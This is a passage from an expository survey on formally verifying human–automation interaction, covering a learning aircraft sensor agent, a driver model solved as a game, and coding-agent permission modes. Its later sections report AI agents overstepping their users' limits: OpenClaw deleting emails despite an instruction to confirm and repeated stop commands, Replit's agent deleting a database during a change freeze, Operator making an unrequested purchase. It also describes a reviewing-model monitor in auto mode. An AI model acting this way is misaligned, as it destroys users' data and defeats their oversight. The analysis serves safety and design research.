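The architecture model leaves out most of the learning and contains only the exchange of warnings and responses that makes learning possible. Ganeriwala and colleagues state in words that the agent should become more likely to give a warning again if the pilot agrees with it, and less likely if he disagrees. They leave "likelihood" and the way it changes out of the model because both depend on the learning algorithm.

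Because the two guarantees leave the agent's judgement open for levels 1 and 2, the model checker can try both answers, and a successful proof covers an agent that has learned either. But the model cannot show whether the agent learns the right thing. For example, an agent would satisfy both guarantees even if each agreement from a pilot made it less likely to warn.

### A warning that nobody answers

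One of the system requirements concerns an unreliable sensor that remains in use. At least one of these must be true:

- The pilot disagreed with the agent's judgement.
- The sensor has only just become unreliable.
- No reliable sensor was available at the previous step.

Ganeriwala and colleagues then let the pilot break his contract. They used AMASE, an extension of AGREE for analysing faults, to add a pilot who gives no response to a warning. Two requirements failed. One was simply that the pilot responds, so its failure was inevitable. The other was the requirement about unreliable sensors, for which AMASE produced a counterexample with two steps:

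| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | sensor 1 | sensor 1 |
| Size of its error | level 1 | level 2 |
| Agent's judgement of it | unreliable | unreliable |
| Pilot's response | none | none |
| Requirement | holds | fails |

At the first step, sensor 1 has just become unreliable, so the requirement holds. The agent recommends switching to sensor 2, which is working. At the second step, the aircraft is still using sensor 1, although that sensor's error has grown. The pilot has not disagreed, the fault is no longer new, and a reliable sensor was available, so none of the three conditions is true.

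The counterexample shows that the design relied on the pilot's answer and did not specify what to do without one. It is not a mode confusion, because the model does not represent what the pilot believes. He may be silent because he is busy or has not noticed the warning.

Such a pilot is easy to imagine after the Memphis incident, and a simulation from the same NASA programme suggests that the problem is general. Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State simulated a day of drone deliveries with 60 flights and one failing battery. According to Neogi and colleagues, the agents did not detect the failure perfectly under any division of the monitoring, and as their workload rose they put off monitoring until it was too late. With AMASE, an analyst had to think of the silent pilot and add him to the model, whereas Bolton's error generators would have produced the omission automatically.

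### Switching after five seconds

In the extended design, the agent switches to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds. This rule seems to directly address the counterexample. Ganeriwala and colleagues do not report rerunning the check with the rule added, though there are reasons to want that check.

They write that the agent makes the switch if the error is "within a safety threshold", but elsewhere they use almost the same words for the largest errors, which always trigger a warning. If the phrase means the largest errors here too, the new rule would not apply to the counterexample, where the errors are only at levels 1 and 2. If it means that the error must be below the threshold, the rule covers the counterexample but not the largest errors, where a pilot's failure to respond is most dangerous. The requirement would also need changing, because it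 allows an unanswered warning to last only one step. Unless a step lasts at least five seconds, the aircraft would violate the requirement while waiting for the pilot.

The rule also adds an indirect mode transition, one of the features on Leveson's list. A pilot who was busy for six seconds may find the aircraft navigating by a different sensor. This is probably better than leaving it on a faulty one, but a user model of the new design would have to include the sensor change, and the display would have to make it noticeable.

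### Thirty-five trials with a scripted pilot

The team built the agent in Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a program that imitates human thinking with memory and if–then rules. Here Soar runs the automation and does not represent the pilot. The agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program comes to prefer actions that have earned it rewards. In each training trial, a sensor developed a random error and the agent decided whether to warn. A script simulated the pilot, and the agent scored +1 if its decision matched the script and −1 otherwise.

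Neogi and colleagues report that the agent's preferences settled after about 35 of the 50 trials. They add that the result was sensitive to the starting values and that deciding when to stop training is "more an art than a science". This matters for verification because two aircraft with the same software and the same pilot could end up with different warning thresholds.

Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences, but they describe those preferences inconsistently. In one table, the pilot wants no warnings about the inertial unit at level 1 or level 2. In the description of the experiment, the scripted pilot wants warnings from level 2 upwards. Yet the agent ended with a score of 0.95, close to the maximum reward, for warning about small errors in the inertial unit. If "small" means level 1, this fits neither description. The same table also has a pilot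 who wants to hear about GPS errors at level 1 but not at level 2, a strange preference that neither of the two guarantees would stop the agent from learning.

The team then tested the trained agent in the flight simulator X-Plane, including runs in which it switched sensors with no input from the pilot. The team gives no figures for these runs and mentions no human participants. The runs show that the software can do what its designers intended, but not whether real pilots would understand the coloured bar or how consistently they would answer the warnings that train the agent.

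The agent earns its reward for matching the pilot's wishes, whether or not it is right about the sensor. A pilot who rejects correct warnings because he is busy would therefore train the agent to stop giving them. A scripted pilot cannot expose this weakness.

### Who checks the agent's contract

AGREE proves that the system meets its requirements if every component meets its contract. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains that AGREE assumes the lowest-level contracts are true, so someone has to verify them with other tools. The paper adds that translating a contract by hand into a property of the component's code is slow and error-prone, and that mistakes can invalidate the proof for the whole system.

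For a component that learns, the hardest part of the argument is showing that the agent always reports errors in the safety range after every possible history of rewards. The proof may be easy if rules that learning cannot alter protect that range, but if the agent learns its response there too, the proof has to cover the learning algorithm.

Neogi and colleagues report that the project team translated the Soar agent into the language of the model checker nuXmv and verified selected safety properties. They also report that an earlier system, which learned a warning threshold for one unreliable sensor, met each of its requirements. Ganeriwala and colleagues include formal verification of the finished agent as the last phase of their method for the three-sensor version, but they give no results from it.

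### A driver made of rules

In most of this field, an operator has to predict a machine. In the second project, the machine is a car that helps its driver, and it also has to predict what he will do. If an inattentive driver will respond to an alert, the car can alert him and leave the braking to him. Otherwise, the car itself has to start braking in time.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, look for a strategy that a car could follow safely. (HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines that a person and a computer control together.) Their method has four stages:

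1. Simulate the driver with a cognitive architecture.
2. Turn the simulated behaviour into a small state machine.
3. Compute a strategy for the car that is safe against that state machine.
4. Test the strategy on the full simulation. If it fails, improve the state machine and repeat.

If the third stage finds no safe strategy, the designer can give the car more powerful actions, such as braking as well as alerting, or give it better information about the driver.

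The survey of human models helps explain this approach. It found that formal models of people rarely deal with uncertainty, while simulation models contain more detail. But it describes cognitive architectures, which are simulation models, as brittle, hard to build and unsuitable for systematic verification. Hajnorouzi and colleagues use the simulation to generate behaviour, then exhaustively search a much smaller model.

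Their driver runs in ACT-R, an architecture that simulates seeing, remembering, deciding and acting in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. He follows another car on a single-lane road and watches the time headway, *thw*, which is the gap between the cars divided by his own speed. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres is a headway of 2 seconds. He changes his acceleration by

Δ*a* = *k*₁ Δ*thw* + *k*₂ (*thw* − *thw*ₜ) Δ*t*,

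where *thw*ₜ is the headway he wants and Δ*t* is the time since he last decided. The first term makes him respond when the gap is opening or closing, and the second moves him towards the headway he wants.

### Thirteen states for a driver

To turn this behaviour into a state machine, Hajnorouzi and colleagues used L\*, the method that the Louvain researchers had used to learn user models from a machine. Here it learned from the simulated human. They divided the headway into four levels, and the learner fed the driver sequences of these levels and recorded the acceleration he chose and the mental rules he used. A few of the accelerations show how it found the states:

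| Earlier reading | Acceleration if the next reading is level 1 | Acceleration if the next reading is level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| level 1 | 0 | 2 |
| level 2 | −3 | 0 |

The driver does nothing when the headway stays the same, speeds up when it rises and brakes when it falls. These three rows differ, so the learner needs three states. It then tried longer sequences and arrived at a model with 13 states and 52 transitions.

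L\* also needs a way to check its finished model. The Louvain teacher could compare a proposed user model with the machine model, but nobody has a complete state machine of an ACT-R driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues instead ran random sequences on both the learned model and the ACT-R driver and looked for differences. They acknowledge that a finite state machine can only approximate a cognitive model, so the 13 states summarise the behaviour the tests happened to reach.

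### Playing against the driver

The next stage treats the problem as a game between two players. The car controls some actions, such as alerting and braking, and the driver and the road together control the rest. A winning strategy for the car keeps it safe whatever the other player does.

An invented example shows how a program finds one. Suppose the gap to the car ahead can be 3, 2, 1 or 0, where 0 is a collision. The gap shrinks by one each turn unless the car brakes. Emergency braking takes effect immediately, while a driver who heeds an alert starts braking one turn later.

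| Driver | Car can only alert | Car can alert and brake |
|---|---|---|
| always heeds an alert | safe from a gap of 2 or more | safe from a gap of 1 or more |
| may ignore an alert | never safe | safe from a gap of 1 or more |

The program works backwards from collisions, much as Oishi and colleagues' program did from the edge of the flight envelope, and removes every situation in which the car cannot be sure of avoiding a collision. The car can always avoid a collision from the situations that remain.

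The table also shows that the automation a car needs depends on the model of the driver. If the driver always heeds alerts, a car that starts at a gap of 2 does not need automatic braking. If the driver may ignore them, the car can still issue an alert at 2, but it must be able to brake automatically at 1.

In the actual study, the car has three modes:

- *Nominal*: it accepts the driver's acceleration.
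- *Advisory*: it gives him a hint to look at the headway again.
- *Intervention*: it overrides him and brakes.

The controller changes mode when the headway or the time to a collision falls below a set limit. Hajnorouzi and colleagues give 1.5 and 2 seconds as example limits. They combined this controller with the learned driver, the two vehicles, errors in the headway sensor and a scheduler, and used the model checker UPPAAL to solve the game. UPPAAL produced a strategy under which the following car never passes the position of the car ahead before reaching its destination, so on a single-lane road the two do not collide. This condition would also hold if the following car never arrived, and it does not require a headway of 1.5 seconds.

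The designers had already specified the three modes and the rules for moving between them, so the solver seems to have had little left to determine. They report no version of the car that failed, and so no case in which they added an action because of the analysis.

The sample run is also puzzling. In nominal mode the car should do what the driver chooses, but in two of the three purely nominal rows it does something else. In one of these, the driver chooses to brake (−2), but the car applies +1 and speeds up, and the row is marked "Safe, no action". This may be a mistake in the table. On a road, this behaviour would be an automation surprise, and the formula they checked would allow it as long as the cars did not collide.

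### How much the simulated driver can vary

Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe the strategy as safe against all admissible human behaviour, but the learned driver model is deterministic and the car ahead follows a preset pattern of movement. The main uncertainty left in the game is the error in the headway sensor. Covering a tired driver, or one who prefers a shorter headway, would require another model and another proof.

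The learned driver also seems to have no response to an alert. The model has 13 states and four headway levels, so its 52 transitions cover each combination once and leave none for a hint. A hint makes the driver look at the headway again, but L\* did not learn whether he notices, ignores or misunderstands it. The method was therefore tested without the inattentive driver it is meant for.

The simulated driver is several other steps removed from a real one. Hajnorouzi and colleagues modified the validated driver model they started from, and they added the timing to the 13-state version by hand. They had not yet used the fourth stage, in which failures in the full simulation are used to improve the state machine. They note that current methods for computing strategies assume the car can observe the whole state of the game, including the driver's mental state. A real car would have to estimate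 that mental state from signs such as where the driver is looking. They call for tests with people, but neither they nor the aircraft team appears to have published any by October 2026.

The strategy also ignores what the driver believes about the car. The simulated driver has no user model of the three modes, so he cannot be surprised when the car brakes for him or come to rely on it. A real driver who found that the car always braked in time might start to follow more closely or look away for longer. His behaviour would then no longer match the 13 states, and the guarantee would not hold even though the car had not changed.

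Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the controller keeps comparing the driver's predicted actions with his actual ones. When the two diverge, the car could switch to a more cautious strategy. But this would make the car respond differently to the same situation from one month to the next, and the driver would need some way to find out that its behavior had changed.

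## Software agents that act beyond what their users expect

A software agent carries out a task for its user by operating other software. A language model reads the request and chooses a step, such as editing a file or sending an email. A tool performs the step, the model reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. In many agents, ordinary program code between the model and the tools allows each action, blocks it, or requires the user's approval first.

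Much like the MD-88 captain, the user of an agent needs to know whether the machine will stop by itself where he expects it to.

### Settings for asking, touching and stopping

Claude Code is an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | read files |
| Accept edits | read and edit files, and run common file commands, in the project folder |
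| Plan | read files and run some commands; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | almost everything, but a second model reviews the riskier actions first |
| Don't ask | only what the user has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | almost everything |

Pressing Shift+Tab changes the mode, and a status bar shows which one is active.

Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, has two settings instead of one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode limits what the agent can do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. The sandbox can be read-only, limited to the project folder, or turned off. The approval policy can require the agent to ask before running any command not already trusted, only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never.

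Users have to know both the approval and sandbox settings to predict what Codex will do. With approval set to "never", it can only read files if the sandbox is read-only, but it can do anything without asking if there is no sandbox. Claude Code's "don't ask" could mislead in a similar way, because a user might take it to mean "go ahead without asking", when the software actually refuses whatever it would otherwise have asked about. A test like the Kookmin one could show how many users make this mistake.

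Agents also differ in how they stop. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent in which a stop signal interrupts the work immediately, but a typed message waits for the next break between turns. In *enclawed* (2026), a stop takes effect only at checkpoints, to avoid leaving data half changed. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that people assume nothing happens while an agent is paused or cancelled, and reports that agent frameworks do not always guarantee this.

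### An instruction that sounded like a mode

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to her computer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that she sent repeated stop commands and permanently lost more than 200 emails.

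Yue expected the agent to ask before acting, but it acted without asking. This differs from the cockpit cases because these accounts do not describe a setting that she misread. "Confirm before acting" was a sentence in a conversation, and the language model did not follow it. An agent's user can type an instruction that sounds like a mode but changes nothing in the permission code.

Anthropic describes a related weakness in Claude Code. If a user in auto mode types "don't push", the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block the agent from uploading code. But the limit exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to add a rule to the settings.

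Developers also write permissions in ordinary language. *FAVA* (2026) examined instruction files for coding agents in open-source projects and found that their permissions often depend on what has already happened and in what order. This makes the permissions harder to replace with a simple list of allowed actions.

### What 695 incidents record

Yue's case is one of 695 that Wang and colleagues collected from two public databases of AI incidents. They sorted the incidents into twelve kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. In 453 incidents, the user was involved at every step. In the other 242, which they call high autonomy, the agent worked by itself for longer stretches. Five of the twelve kinds are closest to the surprises that pilots report:

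| Kind of failure | Incidents | At high autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen for about $31 |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes |
| The user sees the problem too late to prevent it | 60 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
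| An attempt to stop it fails | 42 | 17 | OpenClaw went on deleting emails |
| The user cannot tell what it is doing | 38 | 19 | Claude Cowork tidied a desktop, and a folder of family photographs disappeared |

The databases contain only what people noticed and reported, so the counts do not measure how often each failure happens. Wang and colleagues also define agents broadly, including chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. In a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the list of categories is fairly complete.

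They argue that giving an agent less autonomy changes how it fails, not whether it fails, since all twelve kinds of failure appear at both levels of autonomy. But this only shows that every kind of failure can happen at low autonomy. To show that the risk is similar, they would need to know how many tasks people gave agents at each level.

The taxonomy also doesn't show how many of the incidents were mode confusions, because Wang and colleagues classified what the reports described and did not try to infer what people had believed. The same category could include a user who mistook the agent's mode, who needs a better display, and a user who knew the mode but whose agent ignored an instruction, who needs a limit that the software enforces.

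### Thirty-one people and two agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, examined beliefs more directly. They watched 31 people use Operator and another agent, Manus, both of which can control a web browser. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. Each thought aloud while doing two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

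The first of the five problems they identified was that the agents' behaviour did not match users' mental models. Many participants did not know what the agents could do, how much detail to give them, or what to do themselves while an agent was working.

For example, when making slides, Operator repeatedly asked users to press "Take Over", sign in to Google Slides and then return control. One participant thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and said "you're throwing the job back at me". A user who believes this has no reason to return control, and the agent cannot continue until they do.

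Users also overlooked failures. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one agent error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website or their own computer. Participants still rated the agents highly, with average usability scores between 70 and 91 out of 100, depending on the task.

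Shome and colleagues show what kinds of misunderstanding occur but do not count how many people had each one. Their participants were also using agents for the first time, on simple tasks. Some of the confusion might disappear with practice, although it did not for Sarter and Woods's pilots. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using OpenClaw, explicitly draws the comparison with those pilots. Its participants reported that the agent wrote files and sent emails without warning.

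### A key that approves the plan

The code that handles permissions and stopping can be written as a finite state machine, so an analyst could check it for error states and blocking states, as Degani and Heymann did with an autopilot. The following illustration uses Claude Code's documented behaviour and an invented user model.

In a session where auto mode and bypass mode are unavailable, Shift+Tab cycles through Manual, Accept edits and Plan. When the agent finishes a plan, it prompts the user for approval. Anthropic warns that pressing Shift+Tab at this prompt approves the plan. In this illustration, the key is assumed to select the first option on the list, which in such a session is to accept edits automatically.

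The user needs to know whether the agent will ask before it edits a file in the project. There are therefore two specification classes:

- *Will ask before acting*: Manual, Plan, and Plan ready (the approval prompt is open).
- *Will act without asking*: Accept edits.

The user has learnt that Shift+Tab changes the mode, but not that it does something different at the prompt.

| Event | Machine model | User model |
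|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | Manual |
| User presses Shift+Tab | Accept edits | Accept edits |
| User presses Shift+Tab | Plan | Plan |
| Agent presents its plan | Plan ready | Plan |
| User presses Shift+Tab | Accept edits | Manual |

The last row is an error state. The user wanted to leave Plan and return to Manual, where the agent would ask about every edit, but he has instead approved the plan and the agent starts editing. The row is also a blocking state, because the agent can now edit without asking, which the user model rules out in Manual. The user may therefore notice the mistake, but only after the first edit.

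If he keeps pressing the key without looking at the status bar, the mode he believes the machine is in stays one behind its actual mode. A search of this small model finds seven reachable pairs of states, two of which are error states.

Adding Plan ready to the user model, with the correct transition, removes both errors, and the documentation already contains that information. Alternatively, the machine can be changed so that Shift+Tab leads from the prompt to Manual, as it does from Plan. The search then finds four pairs and no errors, and the user has one fewer exception to remember.

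The illustration probably overstates the danger, because the user could read "accept edits on" in the status bar. It is also not evidence of how many people hold the invented belief.

### Approvals and updates that change the mode

The documentation describes other transitions that an analyst could check in the same way. In auto mode, if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code starts asking the user again. This indirect mode transition is fairly safe because the agent becomes more cautious. The transition back is riskier because auto mode resumes when the user approves the action, so someone who thinks he has approved only one action has also allowed later ones to proceed without a prompt.

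Plan mode can belong to either specification class. Normally the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but in a terminal session where bypass mode is available, even if it is not active, it does not. The model is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt. The user cannot tell from the words "plan mode on" which kind of session he is in. He can learn this from how the session was started, if he knows that it matters, whereas the pilot had no way to find out the capture-start altitude.

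A user model can also go out of date when the developer updates the software. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the default as asking before every file write and command, and users had to enable auto mode themselves. In recent versions, terminal sessions start in auto mode unless a setting or the user's organisation specifies another mode. Claude Code displays a notice the first time this happens. A returning user who misses the notice and relies on what he knew in March will expect the agent to ask when it no longer does. The aircraft agent that learned when to warn its pilot could cause the same problem, although the pilot's own answers, rather than a developer's update, changed its behaviour.

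### What a proof could cover

No published analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to have paired an agent's permission modes with a user model. The existing formal work covers the machine. *Anumati* (2026), for example, model-checks the process by which one agent accepts another's terms of use. All nine properties held for a model with seven main states and a limited number of policy changes, but the model does not represent what a person believes.

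*Metis* (2026) comes closer to the modes discussed here. It defines the permission decision as a function

*d*(*u*, *σ*) ∈ {allow, ask, deny},

where *u* is the action the agent wants to take and *σ* is the state of the session, including its mode. The software applies plan mode first. Otherwise it checks for protected files, then for a matching rule, then for whether the action reaches outside the permitted folders. The mode decides only what these checks leave open. Knowing the mode is therefore not always enough to know whether the agent will ask, so an analyst would have to define the specification classes for each kind of action.

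Rules can also interact in ways a user would not expect. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of an agent with two permissions, one to delete file B once and one to delete file A once. The agent can delete A and then B. But the software uses the first permission that fits, so if the user widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the remaining permission does not cover B. A user who assumes that a broader permission can only allow more will be surprised. *Agenra* searches a finite model for broken workflows like this one as well as for forbidden actions.

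The language model's choices are much harder to search, because they depend on everything in the conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word requests, while the largest pump model that Bolton searched had fewer than 10¹¹ states.

An analyst can avoid this by having the search consider every action the model might choose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes systems that do this by representing the language model as a non-deterministic oracle. Rushby treated his pilot in much the same way. A proof that the agent always asks before editing in Manual would then hold whatever action the model attempted, provided the permission code matched its description. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) recommends concentrating verification on the code that enforces permissions, because this can give guarantees even when other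 components are untrusted. The contracts for the learning aircraft sensor were based on similar reasoning.

Auto mode limits what such a proof can show, because permission also depends on a second language model. The search has to assume that this model could allow or block any action it reviews. The search could still prove that an action the user has marked "always ask" produces a prompt, but not that the reviewing model will stop a harmful action that no rule covers.

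A proof also cannot show whether the agent will do what the user meant. When the journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, he expected a list of prices, but it bought the eggs. If a formal model lets the agent choose any available action, the search will report an unwanted purchase as possible for every agent able to make purchases, however rarely it happens. A designer could instead require the user's approval for every purchase and prove that no sequence of actions avoids this step. Operator would then have had to ask the journalist before buying the eggs. Only an experiment could show whether he would still read such requests carefully after answering fifty of them.
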